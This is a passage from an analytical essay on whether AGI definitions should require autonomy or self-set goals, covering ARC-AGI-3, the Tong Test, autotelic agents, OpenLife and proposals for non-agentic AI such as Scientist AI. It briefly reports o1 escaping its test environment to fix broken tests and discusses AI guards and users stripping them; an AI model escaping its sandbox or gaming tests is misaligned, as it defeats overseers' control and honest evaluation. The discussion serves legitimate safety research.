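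Which score to use depends on whether the claim is about a model or the whole system that people use. The choice can reverse a ranking, since Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard setup but loses to it with the adapter. For a claim about AGI, the whole system seems the better candidate, because the human players remembered what they had been thinking a move earlier, and a laboratory that buys an assistant gets its memory along with the model. However, ARC Prize holds that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup too.

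A harness can also contain strategies that people devised, and then its score is much less informative about the AI. Before the launch, the Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried them on the others. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The strategies built into the harnesses suited some games and were useless in others, whereas the provider adapter preserves only what the model worked out for itself.

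Better memory helps a model combine clues about what counts as winning, but in both setups the designers chose that goal before the game began.

### Inferring a goal and originating one

The Foundation sometimes describes its test as if it measured more than the ability to work out an unstated goal. *ARC-AGI-3* lists "Goal-Setting" among the four abilities tested and calls it "a cornerstone of autonomy". It says the player must determine what to target from "its own intrinsic drive and environmental cues". Elsewhere, the same paper says that players must infer goals, which is more accurate than either "Goal-Setting" or "goal acquisition", the term used in an earlier report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

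The prompt includes the sentence "Your goal is to win." So a person has assigned the final goal before the first move, and the player has to work out what counts as winning. This is goal inference, as when the battery laboratory's assistant has to guess from a folder of test results what the head of the laboratory wants.

*Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) observes that the criteria for judging an AI system's success are typically "fixed and supplied in advance". ARC-AGI-3 does not give the system these criteria, but they are still fixed in advance.

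A system that set its own goals could do badly on the test. If one became interested in the machinery of s5i5 and started arranging it into symmetrical patterns, it would probably get nothing for that level, because the Foundation stops a run when a model has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. The scoring doesn't measure the "intrinsic drive" that the paper mentions, so a system with no drive of its own would get full marks if it made the right moves.

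Some of the human players followed goals of their own. Players received a fixed fee plus $5 for each game they finished, and a few tried to earn more by rushing through the session and abandoning hard games for a larger number of easier ones. The Foundation attributed this to a misunderstanding of the payments and excluded those sessions from its analysis. Excluding them was reasonable for a study of how efficiently people learn unfamiliar games, but it shows how little the test has to do with choosing what to work on.

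One could object that people find most of their goals in their surroundings too. A child who joins a playground game works out its aim by watching the others. A new employee learns what her firm values, and a mathematician usually takes her problems from her field. If human goal setting is mostly like this, ARC-AGI-3 tests most of it, and a definition of AGI that required more would hold machines to a standard that people rarely meet.

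The objection is right that people infer many of their goals, but surroundings can suggest a goal without determining which one is correct. A player who aims for the wrong arrangement in s5i5 has made a mistake, because the game's program determines which arrangement is correct. A mathematician can choose from thousands of problems in her field, and if a colleague chooses a different one, neither of them is mistaken. The child can understand the playground game perfectly and still decide that it is boring and start another.

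The two also respond differently when somebody else's wishes change. If the designers of s5i5 changed the winning arrangement, a good player would aim for the new one as soon as it noticed. A mathematician who loves number theory might do less of it if her university began rewarding something else, but she wouldn't conclude she had been wrong about what she cared about.

Still, the objection has some force if AGI means a machine that can do people's jobs. Most jobs depend much more on working out what a customer or manager wants than on inventing final goals. Success at ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence of that ability, though the games test a simplified version of it. Each level has a definite winning condition, and the player finds out at once when it has been met. But the head of the laboratory may not know exactly what she wants from the test results until she sees what the assistant makes of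 them.

### Why ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI

OpenAI's president said that the AGI era had begun on the day Astra was released, and OpenAI's launch page listed the 99.9% among its achievements. In an analysis published the same day, ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but repeated its position that saturating the test would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Marcus (2026) agreed in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* and predicted many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

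ARC Prize's caution is consistent with its definition of AGI, which requires efficient learning of *any* skill a human can acquire. The games cover a narrow range of skills. A system that did badly on them would fall short of AGI, but one that did well might still be slow to learn other skills, such as running a shop. Aguilera Briones raises a related worry about Chollet's approach, which is that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

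ARC Prize also acknowledges that the games, unlike the real world, have "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals". It says it is exploring how to test open-ended innovation. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require a system to create new ideas. Those tasks would test invention, but the designers could still decide what purpose the ideas serve.

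## Definitions that require a system to set its own tasks

In ARC-AGI-3, a system has to discover a goal that the designers have already set. Some researchers think a general intelligence must also find its own tasks. Some of their requirements are much stronger than others, and most let the designers choose the final goals.

### The Tong Test

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) developed the Tong Test, named after the Chinese character for "general". *The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024) lists five features of AGI: an AGI can do an unlimited number of tasks, generates its own tasks, shares human values, understands cause and effect, and has a physical or virtual body.

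One definition explicitly requires "self-driven task generation". An AGI "must go beyond human-defined tasks" and start actions from its own "purpose" (the quotation marks around this word are in the original). In an open environment, it should know what to do next "without fine-grained instructions or prompts".

Their reason is that nobody can list everything that might happen in a home. A household robot may come across a crying baby, a hundred-dollar bill on the floor beside some spilled coffee, or a small child who asks for sharp scissors. Developers can write rules for many such cases, but a finite set of rules will always miss some.

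Peng and colleagues propose giving a machine a value system from which its tasks arise. In their example, hunger gives a monkey the task of getting bananas. Gravity prevents it from jumping two metres to reach them, so it climbs the tree. Similarly, a machine that values tidiness would decide to clear a messy table. The proposed values have five levels, from survival needs through emotional and social values to the values of a group.

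To test these values, Peng and colleagues would put the system in a simulated room without giving it a clear goal. In their example, a cup is dangerously close to the edge of a table. If the system moves the cup unasked, they count that as a sign that it values safety. The test also covers five abilities (vision, language, reasoning, movement and learning), each with five levels of difficulty, so each system gets a profile of six scores.

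This definition requires a tendency as well as an ability. A robot that would move the cup if asked but otherwise stands idle does not meet it. Neither does the battery laboratory's assistant, which does nothing between requests. The assistant might meet it if the laboratory told it every morning to look around and do whatever needed doing, because that instruction is not very fine-grained.

However, the Tong Test does not require self-directed goal setting in the strongest sense. The designers supply the values, and Peng and colleagues want separate systems to regulate the tasks the machine generates. They also say the fundamental purpose of AGI is to serve human society. A machine that moves the cup is therefore selecting a task within a broad mandate to look after a home.

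BIGAI's *General Testing*, the test's current web page, describes a separate "Autonomy Testing" component, which assesses how well a system defines its own tasks in a home and carries them out. But the page's two leaderboards rank models on tasks that the test supplies. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro leads on everyday household tasks with 24.53, and OpenAI's GPT-5 has 21.54. The scores of these 2025 models don't measure whether any of them would move the cup without being told to.

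BIGAI also compares its systems with children. The abstract of *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, an ICLR talk by Song-Chun Zhu, one of the test's creators, describes a simulated girl, TongTong, who has "her own value system" and whose intelligence the test rates at the level of a three- or four-year-old. Real three-year-olds set themselves many tasks but can do very few adult jobs, so setting one's own tasks can be at most a small part of what makes a system AGI.

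### Agents with an agenda

Kugele and Franklin (2020), in *General Intelligence Requires Autonomous, Cognitive, Intentional Agents*, argue that a general intelligence will probably need to pursue its own agenda, think about more than its immediate surroundings, and connect its internal representations to things in the world. To have an agenda, a system must judge situations by its own motivations, prefer some to others, and choose actions that bring about the ones it prefers.

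Kugele and Franklin's examples require less than self-directed goal setting, although their wording suggests it. They count reinforcement learning agents as autonomous. An agent that learns how much reward each situation is likely to lead to has an explicit agenda, and one that learns only which actions tend to work has an implicit agenda. Yet designers normally write the reward function, which is why Yamada classes such systems as weakly autonomous. Kugele and Franklin say an agent lacks autonomy if it acts at random, or if something such as a parasite has subverted its agenda.

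Their evidence comes from human disorders. They believe that people with reduced autonomy may lose interest in activities, struggle to pay attention or make involuntary movements, and they conclude that a complete lack of autonomy is "surely inconsistent with general intelligence". This inference is weak because a person can lose her drive and keep her intelligence. Poor attention is a better example because it also makes a person worse at assigned work, but she then lacks the ability to keep to a goal, whether she or someone else set it.

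### How an autotelic agent chooses what to practise

Researchers have built agents that choose their own goals in order to learn. Colas, Karch and colleagues call them autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "goal", in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020). In their framework, a goal consists of a representation of what the agent is aiming for and a function that measures progress towards it. For a robot, the representation might be the coordinates where a block should end up, and the function might give a reward once the block is close enough.

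The agent also needs a way to choose between goals. It learns little from practising what it already does perfectly or from attempting the impossible. Many autotelic agents therefore prioritise goals on which they are making learning progress, meaning that their chance of success is changing.

Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, used this idea to train a small language model in Little-Zoo, a text-based world where an agent picks up objects and combines them to grow plants and animals. Some goals are impossible. An agent can't grow a lion in a scene without water, for example, because it needs water to obtain plants. The agent learns as follows:

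1. It considers a set of goals, each of which combines an instruction, such as "grow lion", with a starting scene.
2. For each goal, it estimates its present chance of success. It also looks up what an earlier version of its estimator would have predicted. The learning progress is the absolute difference between the two estimates.
3. It usually picks a goal with a probability proportional to its learning progress, but sometimes picks one at random.
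4. It attempts the goal and records whether it succeeded.
5. It uses the results to improve both its behaviour and its estimates. Because the estimator is itself a language model, a result on one goal also changes the estimates for goals with similar meanings.
6. It calculates its learning progress again and chooses the next goal.

Suppose there were only four goals and the agent chose at random one time in five. With these invented estimates, it would choose as follows:

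| Goal | Earlier estimate | Present estimate | Learning progress | Chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 98% | 98% | 0 | 5% |
| Grow a plant | 70% | 60% | 10 points | 28% |
| Grow a herbivore | 15% | 40% | 25 points | 62% |
| Grow a lion without water | 0% | 0% | 0 | 5% |

The agent would spend most of its time on herbivores, where it is improving fastest. It would also return to plants, because it is getting worse at growing them and the absolute difference counts losses as well as gains. Once it had mastered herbivores, its progress on them would fall to zero and it would move on.

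The experiment had 25,000 goals, of which 80% were impossible and only 0.1% involved carnivores. Within 500,000 attempts, the MAGELLAN agent reached at least 90% success in every category of achievable goals. Neither an agent that chose its goals at random nor one that tracked its progress on each goal separately did so. An agent that used experts' groupings of similar goals learned faster than all three.

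The MAGELLAN agent selects tasks sensibly, but the researchers supplied the set of goals, the test of success and the rule that learning progress is worth pursuing. It could not decide to sort the animals by colour instead. Colas and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in most of the work they survey, where agents choose among goals that designers specified or outcomes that the agents have already experienced. They mention one algorithm, IMAGINE, that goes a little further by recombining parts of familiar sentences to describe goals it has never encountered.

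Whether a system is autotelic can also depend on what counts as part of it. Colas and colleagues give the example of Agent57, which has a mechanism that sets the balance between outside rewards and its own curiosity before each training episode. Agent57's creators did not describe this as choosing a goal, but Colas and colleagues say that Agent57 becomes autotelic if the mechanism counts as part of the agent. If a definition of AGI required autotelic agents, the same software could pass or fail depending on what the judge counted as the system.

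### Whether ability depends on having one's own goals

The usual reply to these proposals is that goals and ability are independent. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom named this idea the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. If one copy of the laboratory's assistant worked on batteries and another on house paint, they would be equally intelligent. The thesis concerns what a system's goals are, not who chose them, but it extends naturally to that question. If changing a system's final goal leaves its ability unchanged, then assigning it a goal it would otherwise have chosen itself should too.

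Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's universal intelligence measure (2007) puts the same separation into mathematics. Informally, they define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simpler environments count for more, so one that needs a ten-bit program has twice the weight of one that needs eleven bits. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate. Nobody can calculate the sum exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program, so it serves as a theoretical standard.

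In this formula the environment issues the rewards, so it determines what counts as success. The agent can choose its subgoals but gets no credit for changing the final goal. An agent that ignored the reward to study number theory would score lower.

Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, objects that the informal definition glosses over different ways of understanding goals, environments and agents. The tester assumes the aim is to win the game, but an agent with its own purposes may be trying to use the game for those purposes, so a low score may reflect a lack of interest. This is a fair warning about interpreting scores, but it doesn't show that an agent without its own purposes would be less intelligent. Anyone who thinks AGI must set its own goals needs to identify something a system can't do, or can't do well, when someone else sets its goals.

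### Learning beyond what anyone assigns

Learning is a plausible reason to require a system to set its own goals. Colas and colleagues point out that people mostly explore the world without external rewards. They report an argument from developmental approaches to AI that only autotelic agents, which set their own goals, can build an open-ended repertoire of skills. A learner that waits for assignments will never get beyond the tasks its teacher has thought of.

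Gaven and colleagues' results give this some support, since choosing goals by learning progress worked much better than practising at random. But the fastest learner in their experiment relied on groupings that people had supplied. A separate program could also calculate the learning progress and assign each goal to the agent, which would end up with the same skills. Under a definition that judges a system by what it can do, like Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, it doesn't matter who or what chose the goals.

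The argument is stronger for systems that have to keep learning while they work. Suppose the laboratory's assistant is bad at interpreting microscope images. It will improve slowly if it has to wait for a chemist to notice, whereas a good human assistant would recognise the weakness and practise. A definition based on efficient learning, like Chollet's, could reasonably require a system to do the same. The assistant would still be practising to be more useful to the laboratory, so the final goal would remain the laboratory's.

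It is also hard to measure how well a system learns when nobody has assigned it a task. Colas and colleagues suggest several indirect measures, such as how much of its environment an agent explores and how quickly it later learns tasks that people set. They concede that researchers really want such agents to behave in ways that people find interesting, which requires human judgement to assess. Two judges with different tastes might therefore disagree about whether a system is AGI.

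### Choosing which problems to solve

Bruiger notes that solving problems is a different skill from "finding, setting, or effectively defining the problems worth solving". Mathematics shows the difference. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark, because solving them is only a proxy for understanding. Mathematicians had already judged these famous problems worth solving, though who chooses the problems is not their main complaint. The Navier–Stokes problem, for which OpenAI disclosed a proof that month, had been on a list of seven prize problems since 2000.

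Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, drew a similar distinction in an April 2025 interview with the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. He predicted that within five to ten years AI systems would be able to propose important scientific conjectures as well as solve them. He evidently considered posing a good question harder than answering one.

Choosing problems well is itself an ability, so the independence of goals and ability does not defeat this argument. The ability would raise a system's score on Legg and Hutter's measure in any environment where a good choice of problem leads to more reward. A tester could also ask a system directly to choose a problem. The argument is therefore a good reason to require that an AGI be able to choose worthwhile problems for a purpose someone else supplies, but not that it choose them unasked or have a purpose of its own.

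Current systems still seem weaker at setting their own tasks than at solving problems. In Epoch AI's tests on its own research work, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A researcher who can't tell which results matter will find it hard to decide what to do next, and one who overrates her own work will abandon bad projects too late. But Epoch assigned the tasks, so its results are more about judgement within a project than about choosing one.

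In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool had a small open model, Qwen3-4B, set its own tasks in a folder of files. It solved the tasks very well but chose them badly. Over several runs, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap year checker, a prime number checker and a temperature converter, all common exercises in training data. It also repeated tasks when it forgot to record that it had finished them. The researchers got more variety by encouraging the model to store each task with its actions and their results. They suspect that the model was never trained to generate tasks, and they expect that such training could help. A four-billion-parameter model is poor evidence about the best systems of 2026, but its failures don't suggest that language models are incapable of choosing tasks, since a lack of training would explain them.

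### Agents left without a task

*Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026), a larger study in a more office-like setting, gave ten models access to the files of four imaginary public services, including a hospital planning its staffing and a city allocating a budget. The files contained problems that needed attention, such as overdue reviews and gaps in the data. Some prompts were completely open, such as "Do what you want." Another pointed to the files and told the model to see what needed doing, and another asked for a short summary.

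| Prompt | Runs in which the model read the service's records | Runs in which it produced something or set itself a task |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 96.9% | 18.7% |
| "See what needs doing" | 90% | 19% |
| Write a summary | 50.0% | 86.0% |

(The middle row covers nine of the ten models.)

The models usually read the records but did nothing with them. When the prompt told those nine models to see what needed doing, they mentioned at least one of the planted problems in 59% of runs but worked on one in only 3.1%. They failed mostly by not acting on problems they had noticed. When they had an explicit task, they did it, often without reading the files they were supposed to summarise.

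Differences in models and setup may explain why this result appears to contradict Szeider's, in which every model kept working. Szeider used leading models and a prompt that invited exploration, whereas Kozachek and Srivastava mostly used smaller or older models, such as GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and gave them no way to contact a user. In 32.4% of the open-ended runs, the model stated that it needed an instruction, which a cautious new employee might well have asked for too.

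The one newer Claude model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, behaved very differently. It replaced Claude Sonnet 4 in the runs that told the model to see what needed doing, and it worked on a planted problem in 87% of them. This suggests that willingness to choose tasks can change quickly from one model to another. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote a file that contradicted the records in 35% of those runs.

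Kozachek and Srivastava's university used the test to choose an assistant for advising applicants. The university picked Mistral Small, one of the least active models, because nothing the model wrote in the test contradicted the records or was boilerplate. The most active model, Apertus, produced something or set itself a task in 90% of its open-ended runs, but in about half of them it wrote only boilerplate. A definition that rewarded activity would have ranked Apertus above Mistral Small, the opposite of the university's judgment. A definition that requires a system to set its own tasks should at least require that the tasks be worth doing.

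### Borrowed goals and living things

Bruiger gives a reason for the requirement that does not depend on performance, arguing that an AI that is not an artificial organism has only its creators' intelligence and none of its own. A living thing constantly rebuilds itself and depends on its surroundings to do so. Food and danger matter to it because it can die. Bruiger thinks that goals come from things mattering in this way, and that a machine to which nothing matters can have only the goals its makers give it.

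Bruiger compares intelligence to flight, arguing that although aeroplanes seem to show that flight has nothing to do with biology, the wish to get from one place to another still belongs to living creatures. The comparison also supports the other side, because an aeroplane flies much faster than a bird without wishing to go anywhere. A machine could likewise have no stake in its work and still do it better than any person. The biological argument may well show that such a machine lacks something important, but the machine would be no less able.

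Bruiger defines intelligence biologically as the ability to survive and accepts that this makes every living thing intelligent. Moss is intelligent under this definition, but a program that proves theorems is not. The definition is coherent, but it does little to help decide whether a machine is about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks.

Artificial life researchers Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tried to give language models something at stake. In *OpenLife*, they ran six agents on the internet for about twelve weeks, using models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Each agent had a long-term memory and a budget that shrank with every call to its model, and the researchers treated running out of money as death. Without assigned tasks, the agents produced essays, games and more than a thousand pieces of music.

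None of the agents supported itself. Each started with $600, and when it became clear that none would earn enough to continue, the researchers began paying them $15 a day. On day 85, a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays by one of the agents, the first money any of them had earned on its own. Earning money was difficult partly because websites often demand phone numbers and other proof that a user is human. Masumori and colleagues also found that a language model that competently solves the problems it is given is "markedly weaker" at finding the problems that matter for its own survival.

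In late April, Masumori and colleagues deleted the software's original instruction that each agent had no independent goals and should not pursue self-preservation, and instead described the agent as artificial life. The number of spontaneous messages, meaning those that nobody had prompted in the previous 15 minutes, then rose steeply. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the new wording from that of other changes they made. In Szeider's experiment, where nothing was at stake, no agent asked for more abilities or tried to continue beyond its session.

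OpenLife doesn't show that a threat to a machine's existence gives it goals of its own, because the researchers chose survival as the aim and built the budget that enforced it. Bruiger probably wouldn't count the agents as organisms anyway, since they don't build or repair themselves, whereas a living body maintains itself and so does each of its cells. By that standard, software running on ordinary computers could never be AGI, even if it chose its own research problems and solved them better than any scientist. Bruiger also doubts that it would be wise to build a machine that met the standard, because its goals could conflict with those of its makers.

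## Proposals for general AI without autonomy

Like Bruiger, several other researchers doubt that machines should have goals of their own. They want the generality and performance of AGI without the autonomy, because they fear that people could lose control of a very capable system that acts by itself. Their proposals assume that a system can have the first two properties without the third. The definition of AGI has practical consequences for these proposals, since a law against AGI might forbid the systems they recommend unless the definition requires autonomy.

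### Aguirre's triple intersection

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) takes AGI to mean "Autonomous-General-Intelligence", the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. By intelligence he means competence at cognitive tasks, which is close to what other definitions call performance. He thinks only humans currently have all three, and that a machine with all three could replace people wholesale.

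The essay is inconsistent about how much autonomy this takes. One of its tables lists self-direction among the abilities that AI systems lacked. Aguirre defines self-direction as developing and pursuing one's own goals from internal motivation, and he counts it as an ingredient of autonomy. According to the podcast network TWiT, he also described autonomy in an interview as the ability to pursue goals independently. But his proposed rules require much less. They count a system as strongly autonomous if it performs, or "can easily be made to perform", many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight. His examples are driverless cars and financial trading bots, which pursue goals that people gave them, so the rules require only execution autonomy.

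The rules are stricter for systems that are strong in more of the three properties. In this scheme, a safety case is a developer's documented argument that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level.

| Strong in | Required before training | Required before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing |
| One | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| Two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
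| All three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees bounded risk, and features such as a kill switch that nobody can remove |

Developers of systems with all three properties would also face strict liability, paying for harm even if nobody proves they were at fault. They could avoid this by showing that a system is weak, narrow or "passive". Aguirre hopes that most companies would then wait to build full AGI until they could make it controllable.

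The scheme's only outright prohibition is a cap on computing power. Until countries agree to lift it, no model may exceed 10²⁷ operations in training or 10²⁰ operations per second in use. Aguirre wants the cap to apply to any AI model, so it would also prohibit a sufficiently large system that only answered questions.

### How Scientist AI would answer a question

Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the psychometric definition, has a more detailed proposal for a capable system without autonomy. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes Scientist AI, which would explain and predict events without trying to bring any of them about. In June 2025, Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it.

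Scientist AI combines a world model, which proposes theories about what causes what, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. For example, the battery laboratory could ask whether a cell with a new additive will last five hundred charging cycles.

1. The world model generates theories that could explain the laboratory's existing results.
2. It weights each theory by multiplying two numbers. One is how probable the theory makes the existing results. The other is a prior, which favours simple theories and halves with every extra bit needed to state the theory.
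3. The inference machine receives the question and a candidate answer, such as "yes".
4. It works out how probable each theory makes that answer, and averages these probabilities using the weights.

If X is the question, Y the answer and T a theory, the average is:

P(Y | X, data) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | data)

With two theories and some invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Theory | Length | Relative prior | Probability of the existing results | Weight | Chance that the cell lasts |
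|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The additive protects the electrode | 10 bits | 4 | 0.2 | 57% | 90% |
| The additive only delays the damage | 12 bits | 1 | 0.6 | 43% | 20% |

The answer is 60%. A system that adopted the likelier theory would have given 90%, and Bengio and colleagues want to avoid this kind of overconfidence. There are far too many possible theories to go through, so a neural network would learn to approximate the average, mostly from examples that the world model generates. When Bengio and colleagues published the plan, researchers had tried these methods only on short theories in particular fields, using networks much smaller than those of leading models.

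The Scientist AI proposal excludes goals chosen by designers as well as goals the system chooses itself. Bengio and colleagues say that dangerous agency needs intelligence, affordances (ways to act on the world) and goal-directedness, which means preferring one outcome to another. A chess program is goal-directed in this sense because it prefers winning, although its designers chose that goal. Scientist AI would have no preference about whether the battery lasts. It would output only probabilities and explanations, and it would keep no memory of its interactions with the world from one question to the next.

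Even a system like this can influence events, because people act on its answers. A forecast that a candidate will win an election could help the candidate win. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest asking what would happen in an imaginary world where the system does not exist or has no effect on anything.

### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, had earlier argued for separating general ability from agency. His 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* describes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a limited task. At the battery laboratory, one service might search the literature, another might run simulations and a third might check a design for fire risk. Some services would build new ones, so the collection could take on unfamiliar work and keep improving without any single system pursuing a goal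 across all of it.

In this model, the services are general only as a collection. A definition of AGI that is applied to one system at a time might therefore never be met, even if the services together could do everything a person can. Aguirre recommends a similar arrangement, in which people can monitor how the components work together. He accepts that the whole could be highly general and capable even though no component comes close to AGI.

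### What a ban on AGI would cover

A ban on AGI would allow or prohibit these systems depending on how it defined AGI. Suppose a country bans AGI and four systems meet the required generality and performance. The columns show other requirements the definition might include.

| System | No autonomy | Execution autonomy in actual use | Execution autonomy, in use or easily added | Self-directed goal setting |
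|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only answers questions, and is hard to turn into an agent | Banned | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Only answers questions, but is easy to turn into an agent | Banned | Allowed | Banned | Allowed |
| Carries out assigned projects alone | Banned | Banned | Banned | Allowed |
| Acts alone and chooses its own final goals | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |

Aguirre's wording corresponds to the fourth column. It suits a regulator better than a test of actual use, because under that test a company could release a system as a harmless adviser and leave its customers to turn it into an agent. A ban based on the last column would be a poor one, because it would allow a system to run a company or carry out a cyberattack by itself as long as a person had told it to.

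The psychometric definition of AGI that Bengio helped write does not require autonomy, so a ban on AGI under that definition could cover the Scientist AI that he recommends as a safer alternative. Scientist AI might still fall outside the definition, which requires long-term memory storage, because it is supposed to retain little between questions. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI treats autonomy as a choice about deployment, so a system that only answers questions could also qualify as AGI under its definition. But its tests favour interactive work, and Bengio and colleagues accept that many human tasks require agency. A system that only answers questions might do badly on those tasks unless the testers carried out its advice.

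### Why users turn tools into agents

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described tools and agents as programs that differ in their last step. Both calculate which action would score best on some measure. A tool then displays the result, as Google Maps displays a route, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky found this reassuring because programmers can choose the version that displays the result. But this also makes it easy for someone else to choose the version that acts.

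In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that agents will beat tool AIs on both cost and ability. The cost argument uses Amdahl's law, which implies that if a human supervisor accounts for a share *s* of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*s* times as fast. A trading firm whose staff take up half the time of each decision can at most double its speed, however good its software becomes. Customers also usually want a result, such as reaching a destination, more than advice on how to get it.

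Human oversight may also stop improving results. For some years, teams of people and chess programs benefited from having the people choose among the moves the programs suggested. According to Branwen, from about 2007 teams increasingly won by exploiting human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

The move towards fewer permission prompts in Claude Code supports this part of the argument.

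On ability, Branwen argues that a system learns faster if it can choose what to observe. For example, suppose an electrolyte fails above some temperature between 0 and 100 degrees, and a laboratory wants to find that temperature to within a tenth of a degree. Testing at random temperatures would take roughly a thousand attempts. A system that chose each temperature could test at 50 degrees, then at 25 or 75 depending on the result, and continue halving the range. It would need about ten tests, because halving the range ten times narrows it to less than a tenth of a degree.

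Branwen adds that an agent can always decline to act, so an agent with enough experience to know when acting is unhelpful should do at least as well as a tool.

But Branwen uses the word "agent" broadly. He counts a network's choice of which part of a picture to examine, or how long to keep computing, as an action. Ordinary language models make similar choices while answering a question, and these require no goal in the outside world. Even the temperature search needs only execution autonomy. The argument gives developers good reasons to let systems choose their own steps, but no particular reason to let them choose their final goals.

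Branwen and Bengio draw different lessons from AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which learned to play at a professional level by studying human games and became superhuman by playing against itself. Branwen credits the freedom to try new moves. Bengio and colleagues credit the rules of Go, which let the program generate unlimited practice games without touching the real world. They hope that a good world model could do the same for science. However, the rules of Go fit on a page, while a machine would have to learn the rules of battery chemistry from data. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this approach has generally worked less well with learned world models.

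### A loop around an answering system

Even a system that never acts can become part of one that does. A short program could turn Scientist AI into a battery researcher as follows:

1. It lists possible experiments and asks how likely each one is to lead to a longer-lasting battery.
2. It sends the most promising experiment to the laboratory's robots.
3. It adds the results to the information that it supplies with the next question.
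4. It repeats the process until somebody stops it.

Bengio and colleagues themselves warn that a user could create an agent, deliberately or not, by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve a goal and carrying out the answers. The program above supplies execution autonomy and, with a mandate as broad as "improve our batteries", some task selection. It does not supply self-directed goal setting, because the person who wrote the program chose the goal.

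A tool might even recommend that it be turned into an agent. *Tools want to become agents*, a short online post, points out that the best plan for achieving a goal uses all the available resources effectively, including the AI itself. If the head of a battery laboratory asks a tool for the fastest way to improve her batteries, an honest answer may be to let the tool run the experiments. The tool can give this answer without any desire for freedom, and she can still refuse.

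Training can also produce agency without a separate program. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI systems tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. It cites, among other examples, OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests, an unexpected step towards an assigned goal.

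The AI researcher Richard Ngo is less sure that ability brings agency. He argues that agency consists of particular skills that a system is unlikely to develop unless training rewards them. Evolution selected our ancestors for both acting and understanding, so the two seem inseparable to us, but a model trained only to answer questions might know more than any person without becoming an agent. Ngo also expects commercial pressure to favour training methods that produce agents, because agents are more useful, so general AI without agency may be technically possible but rare in practice.

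### How the proponents reply

Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests limiting a system's ability to plan, or designing it to avoid questions about what to do. The second idea would exclude questions a laboratory would want to ask, such as "Which electrolyte should we test next?" It may also be easy to evade. A user could ask how likely each electrolyte is to last longest, which is a question about the world, and then test the most likely one.

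His legal test deals with the loop more directly. To count as passive, a system must have very little ability to act or do complex tasks without direct human control, "even under modest modification". An answering system fails the test if a few lines of code can make it act, and its developer faces strict liability if the system is also general and highly capable. This would change the incentives behind Branwen's economic argument. Branwen allows that regulation may slow or stop the adoption of agents in some places but expects the pressure to remain. The reply's success would therefore depend on enforcement, especially once people can download a model and modify it privately.

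Bengio and colleagues propose using a Scientist AI to guard other systems, including other copies of itself. The guard would estimate the probability that an answer or action causes harm, and block it if the probability is above a set limit. They say the guard must be at least as capable as the system it checks. A guard could stop the battery program from ordering a dangerous experiment while letting it order hundreds of safe ones, so the guarded program would be safer but still an agent. They also want laws and treaties, because a malicious user could remove the guard.

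According to Branwen's summary, Drexler replies that narrow tools will win in the market despite the advantages of agency. The growing use of general-purpose agents counts against this forecast, although those agents rely on many specialised programs. Drexler does not dismiss the dangers of agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, an online post, quotes him as writing that "their importance is assumed, not debated". It also argues that people could probably use any method for building a well-behaved AGI to build a badly behaved agent. If so, the possibility of misuse is not an objection specific to tools.

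These replies show how to make the change from tool to agent harder, slower or more expensive, but not that a very capable answering system would stay one if its users wanted an agent.

### Which grade of autonomy creates the risk

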